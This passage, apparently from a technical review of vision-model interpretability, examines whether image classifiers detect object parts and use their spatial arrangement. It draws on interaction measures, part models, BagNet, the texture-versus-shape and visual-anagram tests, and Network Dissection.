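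Their measurements of p, between about 0.9 and 1.5, come from three language models, not image classifiers. With ten words chosen from each sentence, the models had about 30 to 50 sizeable interactions out of a possible 1,024, well under the theoretical limits of roughly 180 to 290. Newer work also focuses on text. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports the same sparsity in more recent language models, and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that the strongest 3 per cent of interactions can closely match a model's outputs on masked inputs.

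The evidence on images comes mainly from small tasks. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) trained networks to pick out the digit 3, to pick out faces with eyeglasses, and to tell birds from pieces of background. They also classified three-dimensional objects made of points, whose parts people had already labelled. They counted an interaction as salient if its strength was more than 5 per cent of that of the strongest interaction, and found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input.

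They then checked whether the same interactions recurred, as one would expect of concepts. With a stricter cut-off of 10 per cent, a list of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60 to 80 per cent of the salient ones in a category. Most interactions also consistently raised or consistently lowered the score. For motorbikes, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score in all five examples shown, while the combination of handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered it. Two networks trained on the same task shared 50 to 95 per cent of their salient interactions, with more overlap among the strongest. Randomly chosen sets of the same size usually shared less than 5 per cent.

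In one experiment, Li and Zhang coloured every bird blue and every background red, so that the network could use colour alone to get the answer. Interactions among several patches then made up a smaller share of the total. This is expected if the measure tracks real combinations of evidence, because a network that relies on colour doesn't need to combine patches.

### Objections

Li and Zhang themselves raise the possibility that interactions are only a "mathematical transformation" of the scores. An exact fit is guaranteed because there are 2ⁿ interactions to reproduce 2ⁿ scores. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes the full set of interactions as the most faithful explanation of its kind and also the most complex. The case for calling interactions concepts therefore depends on their being sparse and on the same ones reappearing,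 not on how accurately they add up to the scores.

How sparse the interactions are depends partly on how one calculates them. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) changes the extraction method and gets sparser interactions than the original formula. The original formula also makes a simple "any of these" rule look very complicated. If any one of ten blue patches is enough for "sky", all 1,023 non-empty sets of patches have an interaction of 1 or −1. Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge this case and suggest treating such a rule as a single concept and removing it first.

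Interactions can also arise without any mechanism dedicated to a combination. For example, the eye unit worked out by hand earlier has a single interaction when its bias is −4, of strength 1, among the disc and the two curved edges. When its bias is −1, it has seven: 1 for the disc, 0.5 for each edge, 1 for each of the three pairs and −1 for the full set. All seven come from one threshold, so it would be a mistake to read them as seven learned concepts.

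The interactions also don't have to match anything a person would name. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) uses this definition of a concept but states that no theory guarantees that such concepts match human ones. The method also uses only image regions and the final score, so an interaction between the muzzle and ear regions doesn't establish that the network contains a unit for either.

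### The problem of masking a part

The most serious difficulty for image classifiers is that the mask itself can change the response, which also affects the masking test for nearby features. The interactions depend on the baseline, the value that replaces a hidden region. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bird's head made up of forehead, eyes and beak. If the baseline is a blurred forehead, some of the forehead's effect survives the masking, and the formula wrongly attributes it to the eyes and beak. If hidden regions are filled with black instead, they may join into a line that acts as a new pattern.

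The function w(x − 2)(y − 3), which has a single true interaction, shows how large the error from wrong baselines can be. At x = 3 and y = 4, its output is w. The correct baselines are 2 for x and 3 for y, since either makes the product zero, and they give one interaction of strength w. Baselines of 1 for both give 6w for the pair, −4w for x, −3w for y and a constant of 2w. These terms still add up to w, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the error. In general, m wrong baselines can split one true interaction into as many as 2ᵐ terms.

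Ren, Zhou and colleagues also compared five baselines by the interaction effects that masking failed to remove or created, relative to those in the original image. A perfect baseline would score 0. Black pixels (zero) scored worst on handwritten digits, at 1.17, and the average pixel value scored worst on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at 0.80. Their own learned baselines scored best, at 0.22 on the digits and 0.12 on CIFAR-10, though they designed these to make the explanation as simple as possible. Two years later, Li and Zhang still masked digits with zeros and photographs with average values. Their photographs came from other datasets, so the CIFAR-10 score doesn't apply directly, but it casts some doubt on Li and Zhang's results.

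Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found independent evidence for this in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50. The network increasingly classified the images as "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", presumably because of the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original content.

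This undermines interaction scores for such a network, because the formula masks half of the regions in S on average. A drop in the "dog" score may reflect a rise in the "crossword puzzle" score. The same problem also weakens the sparsity theorem, since a steep fall under masking requires a larger p, which allows more interactions.

Vision transformers allow a cleaner test because the tokens for unwanted patches can be removed without replacing them. A convolutional network can't do this because its filters need a complete grid. When Jain and colleagues removed tokens from a small vision transformer, it kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image gone, and when the prediction did change, the new one was usually related. Retraining the ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches missing also reduced the problem, but it produces a different network from the one being studied.

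### Springs between the parts

Masking leaves the muzzle and the ear where they were, so an interaction between them doesn't reveal whether their positions matter. A rule that includes layout needs a cost for parts in the wrong place. Fischler and Elschlager proposed one in 1973, long before the networks in this field existed. Their pictorial structures describe an object as a set of parts joined by springs. To find the object, one looks for the part locations l₁, l₂ and so on that minimise

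E = Σᵢ mᵢ(lᵢ) + Σ_{i,j} dᵢⱼ(lᵢ, lⱼ)

The penalty mᵢ is high where the image looks unlike part i, and dᵢⱼ is the penalty for stretching or squeezing the spring between parts i and j. A dog's ear that has flopped forward adds a small spring penalty, but an ear next to the tail adds such a large one that a spot on the head that looks less like an ear is a better choice.

Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues developed this idea into deformable part models, which they described in full in 2010. Their model has one coarse template for the whole object, called the root, and finer templates for the parts. Each part has a preferred offset aᵢ from the root. The score for an object with its root at p₀ is

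score(p₀) = R₀(p₀) + Σᵢ max_p [ Rᵢ(p) − dᵢ(p − p₀ − aᵢ) ] + b

where Rᵢ(p) measures how well template i matches the image at p, and b is a bias. Each part moves to wherever its match minus its penalty is highest. Suppose the penalty is half the squared distance from the preferred place, in grid steps. An ear that matches with a strength of 2 one step away contributes 1.5, while a better match of 3 found three steps away would contribute −1.5, so the model uses the nearer one. People needed to draw boxes only around whole objects in the training photographs, because training worked out the positions of the parts.

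The penalty also fits into the Bayesian sum. If the ear's displacement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ steps in each direction, the log probability of a displacement falls by its squared length divided by 2σ². A penalty of half the squared distance therefore corresponds to σ = 1. A part that moves a lot, such as a tail, should have a larger σ and so a looser spring.

### Votes from network features

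Deformable part models used hand-designed summaries of edge directions. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) replaced these with features from VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The method groups the network's activations into clusters and uses the cluster centres, called visual concepts, to detect small visual patterns. It then combines these patterns to find parts of vehicles, such as a wheel or a headlight. The calculation is the same as in the dog example, except that small patterns vote for a part instead of parts voting for an object.

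For each pair of a visual concept and a part, they first recorded where the concept responds relative to the centre of the part. A concept for the top of a wheel, for instance, responds slightly above the wheel's centre. This gives a frequency Fr(Δp) for each offset Δp. Next they measured the distance r between the concept and the most similar activation nearby, both at places where the part is present and at places where it is absent. From the two distributions of distances, F⁺ and F⁻, they computed the log likelihood ratio

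Λ = log [ (F⁺(r) + ε) / (F⁻(r) + ε) ]

where ε is a small constant that keeps the ratio finite. On a new image, a concept's vote for a part at a given offset is

vote = 0.3 Λ + 0.7 log( Fr(Δp) / U )

with U a constant. The second term is the penalty for a misplaced piece. The final score for a part at each position is the sum of the votes from 45 concepts, after any negative vote has become zero.

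The model handles the cushion by replacing negative votes with zero. Wang and colleagues explain this with the saying that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". In the dog example, replacing the negative votes raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.47. But a missing piece then never counts against a part, even when the place where it belongs is in full view. The sum also treats the 45 votes as independent, although several concepts often respond to overlapping pieces of the same part.

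### Results under occlusion

Wang and colleagues tested the model on cars, aeroplanes, bicycles, motorbikes, buses and trains. The training images showed whole vehicles. For harder tests, they pasted two, three or four unrelated objects over each vehicle, covering 20 to 40, 40 to 60 or 60 to 80 per cent of it. A detection counted as correct if the area its box shared with the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered (an intersection over union of at least 0.5). They reported average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the true parts with few false alarms at every threshold.

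Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, first proposes boxes and then classifies what is in each. Without occlusion, it scored 55.5 per cent and the voting model scored 53.1. The best single visual concept for each part scored only 15.8, so combining the evidence made a large difference. When objects covered part of the vehicle, the voting model scored higher on average at every level of occlusion, though Faster R-CNN remained clearly better on buses.

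*DeepVoting* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2017) turned the procedure into two extra layers on top of VGG-16. The first layer compares each position with 256 learned visual concepts and replaces negative matches with zero. During training, it discards a random half of the responses so that the network learns to work with incomplete evidence. The second layer casts the votes with filters of 15 × 15 positions, which span about 240 pixels. The filters consist of ordinary convolutional weights w(k, d), one for each concept at each offset. A missing concept contributes nothing, but a concept in the wrong place can count against the part through a negative weight.

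The table gives the mean average precision in per cent for both studies. DeepVoting+ is a version trained on whole photographs instead of images cropped to the vehicle.

| Model | No occlusion | 20–40% covered | 40–60% covered | 60–80% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, trained by Wang and colleagues | 55.5 | 35.0 | 26.2 | 18.0 |
| Compositional voting | 53.1 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 20.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained by Zhang and colleagues | 73.6 | 48.3 | 35.0 | 23.0 |
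| DeepVoting | 72.0 | 53.7 | 42.6 | 31.6 |
| DeepVoting+ | 74.0 | 58.0 | 46.9 | 35.2 |

The Faster R-CNN that Zhang and colleagues trained for the same task beats the original voting model at every level of occlusion, so the voting model's earlier lead was probably due partly to a weak competitor. DeepVoting is better evidence for voting. It scores slightly lower than the stronger Faster R-CNN without occlusion, but much higher when occlusion is heaviest. With most of the vehicle covered, DeepVoting keeps 44 per cent of its score without occlusion, against 31 per cent for Faster R-CNN. DeepVoting+ is the fairer comparison, because it and Faster R-CNN were both trained with the vehicle's surroundings included. DeepVoting+ leads by 0.4 points without occlusion and by 12.2 at the heaviest level.

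Zhang and colleagues investigated why Faster R-CNN does worse. Under the heaviest occlusion, its proposed boxes still included 92.7 per cent of the true parts. Adding all the correct boxes by hand raised its score only from 23.0 to 24.2, so most of its errors come from misclassifying boxes that contain, for example, half a wheel and half of something else.

Votes from far away help a little. Narrowing the voting filters from 15 × 15 to 11 × 11 positions lowered the score under heavy occlusion from 31.6 to 30.6. The fixed offsets require the vehicle to be a standard size, so a separate network has to estimate its scale first. In a side view of a car at that size, the headlight is typically about 64 pixels to the left of the wheel and 48 pixels above it. The distance between a dog's muzzle and tail varies, and Zhang and colleagues left animals for future work.

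In one example, a bird completely covers a car's licence plate, and DeepVoting still locates the plate, mainly from the windscreen. This is useful for finding plates, but it causes a problem when a classifier uses the detections as evidence for "car". If the windscreen is used as evidence for the plate and the headlight, and all three are then used as evidence for the car, the classifier has counted the windscreen three times.

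## Does the arrangement of the parts matter to the network?

A rule that only adds up evidence gives the same score wherever the muzzle and eyes are, while a rule with springs lowers the score if the muzzle is above the eyes. Ordinary photographs of dogs can't show which kind of rule a trained classifier follows, because the muzzle is nearly always in its usual place. Researchers have therefore built networks that cannot use the overall layout, and made images in which the layout is wrong.

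### BagNet

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that cannot use the arrangement of distant parts and measured how well it did. They started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which combine the channels at one position and ignore its neighbours. This limits the receptive field of the last layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. The network, BagNet, turns the patch at each position p into a list of 2,048 numbers, h(p), and computes the score for class c as

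score(c) = (1/N) Σ_p w(c) · h(p)

where N is the number of patches and w(c) holds the weights for that class. The order of the terms makes no difference to a sum, so any rearrangement that leaves the patches intact leaves the score unchanged. Brendel and Bethge point out that for such a model, five loose wheels are better evidence of a bike than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

BagNet is nevertheless quite accurate. With 17-pixel patches, its five highest-scoring labels included the correct one for 80.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6 per cent. A 33-pixel patch covers 2 per cent of the image. In the dog photograph, it could hold an eye or a nose, but not the whole muzzle.

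The patches with the most evidence for a class are sometimes parts of the object, such as a flamingo's beak, and sometimes not. BagNet often recognises the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

Bayes' rule helps to explain why a classifier can do so well without using layout. The arrangement of a muzzle and two eyes is evidence for a dog only if photographs without dogs sometimes produce the same detections in a different arrangement. Suppose that, among photographs where all three detectors respond, the layout is normal in 99 per cent of those with dogs and 90 per cent of those without. The likelihood ratio for the layout is then 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, compared with 9 for the muzzle in the earlier example. Learning the layout would therefore barely improve accuracy during training, and a network that had learned it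 would give nearly all intact photographs the same labels as one that hadn't.

### How much ordinary networks resemble BagNet

In one comparison of BagNet with ordinary networks, Brendel and Bethge found that the class scores of VGG-16 had a correlation of 0.70 with those of the 9-pixel BagNet, 0.79 with the 17-pixel version and 0.88 with the 33-pixel version. These correlations are weak evidence that the networks classify images in the same way, since any two accurate classifiers will give high scores to many of the same classes.

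They also turned photographs into textures, using a method that scrambles the layout but preserves the statistics of a network's hidden activations. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, while people found the scrambled images much harder. The method is designed to preserve the kind of information VGG-16 computes, so the test favours VGG-16. The method does not work for ResNets and DenseNets.

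To compare the networks, Brendel and Bethge masked patches covering about a quarter of the image with their average colour, first one at a time and then all at once. In BagNet, the drops in the score from masking each patch separately add up to the drop from masking them all together, as long as the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart. The sums matched less closely in deeper and more accurate networks, so these networks combine distant regions in ways that BagNet cannot.

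Finally, they used BagNet's scores to choose which regions of an image to hide from other networks. Hiding the 100 most important squares of 8 × 8 pixels, about 13 per cent of the image, reduced the average probability of the leading class to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. The 17-pixel BagNet chose these squares better than four methods that had full access to the network being tested.

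All of these networks therefore depend on many of the same small regions, but they may still use the arrangement of those regions. A classifier that required the muzzle to be below the eyes would also lose confidence when the muzzle was hidden. BagNet shows that a network can classify most of ImageNet without using the arrangement of the parts. To find out whether another network uses it, one has to rearrange the parts without changing them.

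### Arrangement inside a part and between parts

BagNet is sensitive to layout within a patch. It keeps some 3 × 3 filters, so it could contain a unit like the eye unit worked out by hand. In that case, swapping the eye's two curved edges would change h(p) and reduce the evidence. Moving the whole eye to the dog's paw would only change where the same h(p) appears in the sum.

Something similar can happen in ResNet-50, which also averages its last activation maps over all positions. Suppose two of these maps are a muzzle map m(p) and an eye map e(p), with weights of 2 and 1 for "dog". Their contribution to the score is

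(1/49) Σ_p [2m(p) + e(p)]

for a map of 7 × 7 positions. If the muzzle response moves from below the eyes to above them, the total is the same. The arrangement can affect the score only if an earlier step has already registered it, for instance in a unit that responds to a muzzle one step below a pair of eyes. The left and right dog-head pathways in InceptionV1 do register relations of this kind within a head. ResNet-50 has wide enough receptive fields for such units, but training may or may not produce them.

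The weights of a muzzle detector describe the layout inside the muzzle, while any sensitivity to the muzzle's position relative to the eyes depends on later units. So even a carefully arranged detector doesn't show whether the muzzle's position affects the classification.

### Texture and outline

The best-known evidence about shape comes from images with conflicting cues. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave a cat the skin of an elephant using style transfer, a method that repaints one image with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified the resulting image as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9 per cent, followed by "indri", a kind of lemur, at 26.4 per cent and "black swan" at 9.6 per cent. For a picture of elephant skin alone, the probability of "Indian elephant" was 81.4 per cent.

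The full test has 1,200 images in 16 categories. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that people choose the category of the shape about 95 per cent of the time, while standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture on 70 to 80 per cent of trials. Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted so that texture no longer indicates the class. The network learned to rely on shape, so they concluded that the architecture wasn't the cause of the preference for texture.

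The usual measure, shape bias, is the number of choices that match the shape divided by the number that match either cue. It can be high even when a network is poor at recognising shapes. A network that gets the shape right in 60 of the 1,200 images and never gets the texture right has a shape bias of 100 per cent. Doshi and colleagues use a corrected version,

√(S / (S + T)) × √(S / n)

where S is the number of correct shape choices, T the number of correct texture choices and n the number of trials. For this network it gives 0.22. They also removed the conflicting texture from the background while leaving the object unchanged. Even the corrected score then rose substantially across 86 models, although none of them had become any better at recognising shapes.

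A newer test suppresses one cue at a time instead of making cues compete. Using this method, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) found no inherent texture bias. The convolutional networks relied heavily on local shape, and modern training methods substantially reduced that reliance. Suppression is never complete, because suppressing texture leaves some fine detail and suppressing shape leaves some contours. The literature review in *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) also describes a trend in recent studies towards more human-like shape processing. The original finding of texture bias therefore comes from one generation of networks and one way of testing them.

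The cat and elephant test also provides little evidence about whether the arrangement of parts matters to the network. The pointed outline of a cat's ear is a shape cue, but it fits inside a small patch of the image. A network could pass the test by recognising ears and paws from their outlines, without using their positions.

### Rearranged silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested the effects of local features and overall shape separately. Some of their images kept an object's local features but disrupted its overall shape. Human accuracy fell to 28 per cent, but the networks AlexNet and VGG-19 gave the same labels as they did for the intact shapes. Other images kept the overall shape but altered the contour at a fine scale. People still recognised these easily, but the networks could no longer classify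 them correctly. The networks apparently used short pieces of contour and some relations between neighbouring pieces, but not the overall shape.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, ran a related experiment with silhouettes of animals. They cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. A bear's head then faces one way and its legs the other, but away from the join, every piece of outline has its original shape or the mirror image of it. This version is called "Frankenstein" in the published data, *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception* (2022), which also include whole and fragmented silhouettes. The rearrangement made people less accurate but had little effect on the networks.

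Doshi and colleagues object to this method because flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing and a black silhouette may hide small differences in layout. Silhouettes are also unlike the photographs on which the networks trained. A network that recognises an animal's outline from only a few pieces of contour might use more of the layout when fur and eyes are visible.

### Visual anagrams

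Doshi and colleagues designed a test that changes only the layout of a picture. It uses visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles in different arrangements. One arrangement might show a wolf and the other an elephant.

They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the model computed one change that would make the picture more like a wolf and another that would make the rearranged picture more like an elephant. They then put the second change back into the original order and added it to the first. All the pictures have the same "simple black paint texture" on a grey background.

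The test has 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal. A network's configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which it recognises both animals. "Configural" refers to the spatial relationships between the components of an object, and *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition* (Jang, Sinha and Boix, 2024) uses the word in the same way. A network that used only the contents of the tiles would give both pictures in a pair the same label and score zero. Guessing at random among the nine animals gives 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent.

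Each picture is 256 pixels wide, with tiles of 64 pixels, but the networks received only the central 224 pixels. The crop trims different edges of a tile depending on the tile's position, so the two pictures didn't contain exactly the same pixels. New patterns also appear where tiles meet. BagNet is a useful control for both problems, because each patch it uses can contain a seam but not the whole animal.

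The table compares six of the 86 trained models. ImageNet accuracy here counts only the network's first guess.

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy, % | Configural shape score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Labels | 41.4 | 2.8 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Labels | 55.1 | 1.4 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labels | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Labels | 76.4 | 23.6 |
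| DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer | Images without labels | 84.1 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Images with captions | 75.0 | 77.8 |

The ordinary ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP model have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but the ordinary ViT-B/16 recognised both animals in 17 pairs and SigLIP did so in 56. This shows that accuracy on intact photographs doesn't reveal whether a network uses layout. Similarly, in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, people and networks both classified the original colour images perfectly, but when only fragments of the contours remained, most networks scored little better than chance. Human accuracy ranged from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, depending on how fragmented the contours were.

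ResNet-50 recognised both animals in 12 of the 72 anagram pairs (16.7 per cent). That is more than a rule that only counted tiles could manage, but far below the best transformers, which came close to the human score. The human participants saw each picture for three quarters of a second, then a mask of random noise, and then chose among nine icons.

BagNet's low scores show that patterns up to 33 pixels wide at the seams are not enough to solve the anagrams. They don't rule out slightly larger patterns around a seam, but these would have to identify two different animals in most pairs to explain SigLIP's score. The weaker networks often recognised one animal of a pair, so the pictures' unusual style isn't their main obstacle. Doshi and colleagues later tested all 86 models on 1,440 pairs, and the new scores correlated with the original scores at 0.99.

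Training on stylised images greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the configural shape score. The same was true of training against small adversarial changes to the image, and of allowing only the most active units in each layer to respond. These methods make a network prefer shape to texture, but apparently do little to make it sensitive to the arrangement of the whole object.

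### How some transformers use the layout

Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2-B/14 to find out where the arrangement affects the calculation. In one test, each patch token in a chosen layer could attend only to tokens up to one or two steps away, and in the other, only to tokens further away. The extra token that DINOv2 uses for classification could still attend to all tokens.

Restricting attention to nearby tokens, especially in the middle layers, changed the extra token's final state and reduced the configural shape score. Removing only nearby tokens had little effect. Doshi and colleagues conclude that long-range attention is necessary and sufficient for the network's performance on the anagrams.

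However, one restriction removed at least 243 of DINOv2's 256 patch tokens and the other at most 13, because a neighbourhood of up to two steps contains at most 13 tokens. Masks that removed equal numbers would separate the effect of distance from the effect of the number of tokens removed. The ordinary ViT-B/16 provides a partial control, because the same local restriction disturbed it less. Each test also changed only one layer, so nearby tokens could still exchange information in the others.

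Comparing internal activations, without removing anything, led to a similar conclusion. Doshi and colleagues measured how similar a network's activations were for pictures with the same tiles but different animals, and for pictures with different tiles but the same animal. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained with captions, sharing tiles made two pictures' activations more similar. Showing the same animal began to matter just past the middle of the network, and by the last layers sharing tiles made no difference. In ResNet-50, sharing tiles had a larger effect than showing the same animal in every layer.

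The way a transformer represents position also matters. The learned vectors in the ordinary ViT-B/16 mark each patch's absolute position. Other versions give the attention heads information about the relative positions of patches, much like the offset d in a convolutional filter. These versions scored between 38.9 and 52.8 per cent, compared with 23.6 for the ordinary one, although they too learned from labels.

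Doshi and colleagues also conclude that sensitivity to layout comes mainly from the training objective. They suggest that DINOv2 learns it because one network, given small crops of an image, is trained to match the output of another given larger views. Training on captions may have a similar effect, because one caption describes several parts of the image. The explanation is plausible, but the models differ in other ways too, and changing the position encoding alone closed much of the gap to DINOv2.

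A follow-up, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), examines position more directly. It splits the token at position p in image x into three terms,

f(p, x) = μ₁ + μ₂(p) + μ₃(p, x)

The first term is the average over all images and positions. The second is the average at position p minus the first term, so it represents position. The third is the remainder, which depends on the image and so represents content.

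The study applied this to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In the early layers of both DINOv2 and an ordinary ViT-B/16, a simple classifier could predict a patch's position from its token almost perfectly. This information lasted through more layers in DINOv2, but accuracy fell to about 20 per cent in the last layers of both models. By the middle of the ordinary transformer, the position terms had collapsed from a two-dimensional grid to something close to a line, which cannot separately record the vertical and horizontal offsets between patches. In DINOv2, the grid survived through the middle layers while the content terms took in more information from other patches.

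Most of the interaction in attention was between the contents of two tokens. The next largest share was between the content of one and the position of the other, and this share was larger in DINOv2. Such a mechanism could represent both that a patch contains an eye and where the eye is relative to the muzzle. But the study compared only two networks, which differ in patch size as well as training, so we can't conclude from it that the surviving grid causes the higher score.

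*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), the latest summary of this work, combines the two findings by proposing that a network recognises whole shapes by keeping an accurate record of positions while long-range attention enriches the description of each patch. It also says that supervised convolutional networks and supervised transformers fail the anagram test. This is too general, because supervised transformers with relative positions scored above 50 per cent.

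The tiles are arbitrary squares whose edges may cut through an eye or an ear. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the configuration of whole objects and did not directly test how parts combine. A high score therefore shows that a network uses the arrangement of large pieces, but not that it has a separate muzzle detector whose effect depends on where the eyes are.

### Faces

Experiments with faces address that question more directly because they move named parts. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) tested networks trained to identify people on images in which the distance between the eyes, or between the nose and mouth, had been changed. In other images, they replaced the eyes or mouth with those of another person. Both kinds of change altered the networks' representation of the face, but changing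 the distances altered it more.

The comparison shows that convolutional networks can be sensitive to the arrangement of parts. It doesn't establish that layout matters more than the features, because the size of the effect depends on how far the parts move and how different the replacements are. Nearly all faces have two eyes, a nose and a mouth, so the distances between these parts are much more useful for telling people apart than their presence. Training on ImageNet seldom rewards a network for using the arrangement of parts in this way.

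### How people interpret a tiny crop

The silhouettes and anagrams test human sensitivity to the shape of a whole object, but people also use layout at a much smaller scale. Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017), in *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images*, studied crops that people can reliably recognise but that become unrecognisable with any further reduction in size or resolution. The change is often abrupt, and a crop that most people recognise can become meaningless after a barely visible reduction.

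People consistently named an average of eight components in each of these minimal images, such as the eye, ear and mouth in a crop of a horse's head. Ben-Yosef and colleagues built a model to find the same components. It searches the crop for points, contours and regions, tries different ways of matching them to the named components, and scores each match by how the matched features relate to each other.

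They compared two versions of the model. The basic version used the appearance of the components and their relative positions, much like a deformable part model. The extended version added relations such as whether two contours are parallel, whether one continues another, whether a region contains a point, and whether an image edge bridges the gap between two contours. They chose these relations by comparing minimal images with slightly smaller versions that people couldn't recognise, and looking for what had disappeared.

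Each model learned from 120 positive examples and 25,000 negative ones. On new crops of horse heads, men in suits, bicycles and eyes, the average overlap (intersection over union) between the model's components and those marked by people was 0.48 for the basic version and 0.62 for the extended one. The overlap between two people's markings was 0.78. Relative position therefore helped the model partly match people's markings, and the additional relations closed nearly half of the remaining gap to human agreement.

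Ben-Yosef and colleagues then tested whether people use these relations too. In one image they recoloured at most four pixels, so that the horse's eye was no longer darker than its surroundings. They also sketched bicycles whose tubes were no longer straight or parallel. For many of the relations they tested, significantly fewer people recognised the altered image.

Ben-Yosef, Assif and colleagues (2021), in *A model for full local image interpretation*, give an example of how such relations separate a real object from a false match. They collected images that a detector mistook for horse heads. Like BagNet, the detector relies on local features without their arrangement. One image had contours like the top and bottom of a horse's head, but lacked the edge that links them through the mouth in a real head. In ten test images, their model misplaced 6 components when it used relations of this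 kind and 29 when it didn't.

Ben-Yosef and colleagues conclude that human-level interpretation needs relations that feed-forward networks do not use, and probably a second stage that starts from a guess about the object and checks its details. The evidence for the first claim is indirect, because they compared two versions of their own model. A convolutional filter has weights only for features at particular offsets, which resembles the basic version, but several layers of filters could in principle detect that an edge bridges two contours. They did not look for a unit that does this inside a trained classifier.

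## How do you test whether a unit matches a human part?

To test a supposed muzzle detector, researchers compare its activation maps with outlines that people have drawn around muzzles. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose photographs in which people have marked the parts, including some where the part is absent.
2. Run the network on them and record the unit's activation maps.
3. Set a threshold and count every position above it as a detection.
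4. Measure how well the detections match the marked part.
5. Measure how well they match rival labels, such as "head" and "dog".
6. Repeat the comparison on new photographs.

Testing rival labels matters because a unit can match muzzles fairly well and heads much better. Testing on new photographs helps rule out lucky matches, since comparing hundreds of units with a thousand labels will produce some good matches by chance.

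### Photographs with marked parts

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, built the best-known collection of labelled images, Broden, by merging five existing datasets. Its 1,197 labels cover objects, scenes, materials, textures, colours and 234 classes of part. Each part class has 854 example images on average, but some labels have as few as ten. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

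Broden drops distinctions such as left and front, and uses the same word for the legs of different animals. A unit that responds only to cats' legs therefore misses many of the pixels labelled "leg" and gets a low score, even if it detects cats' legs reliably.

PASCAL-Part, one of Broden's sources, is also useful on its own. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari used it in *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts* to train detectors for 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. PartImageNet has part outlines for photographs from ImageNet, so its images resemble those most classifiers are trained on. CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs, marks each part with a single point. A point has no area to compare with a unit's detections, so the usual test is whether the unit's activation map peaks near it.

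### Network Dissection

Zhou and colleagues' method, Network Dissection, treats every unit as if it were designed to outline one of Broden's concepts. It first records the unit's responses at every position in every image and sets a threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent exceed. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the photograph, filling in values between the original positions, and marks the pixels above the threshold.

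For a given unit and label, let M(x) be the marked pixels in image x and L(x) the pixels with that label. The score is the intersection over union across the dataset,

IoU = Σₓ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σₓ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The sums leave out images that have no labels of the kind being tested. When testing a part label, for example, they leave out images with no part labels. A unit counts as a detector for a label if its IoU with that label is above 0.04. If several labels pass, the unit gets the one with the highest IoU.

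The fixed threshold limits how high a unit can score. A unit's detections cover about 0.5 per cent of the dataset, whatever it detects. If muzzles covered 0.1 per cent, even a unit that marked every muzzle pixel would have four fifths of its detections elsewhere, and its IoU would be at most 0.2. For anything that covers more than an eighth of the dataset, the limit is below 0.04. These limits are approximate because the sums leave out some images.

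The cut-off of 0.04 is low, because two regions of equal size reach it when they share only 8 per cent of their area. But it is well above chance. Two regions that each covered 0.5 per cent of the dataset and were placed at random would have an IoU of about 0.0025. Zhou and colleagues describe units for buses and aeroplanes, with IoUs above 0.25, as good detectors.

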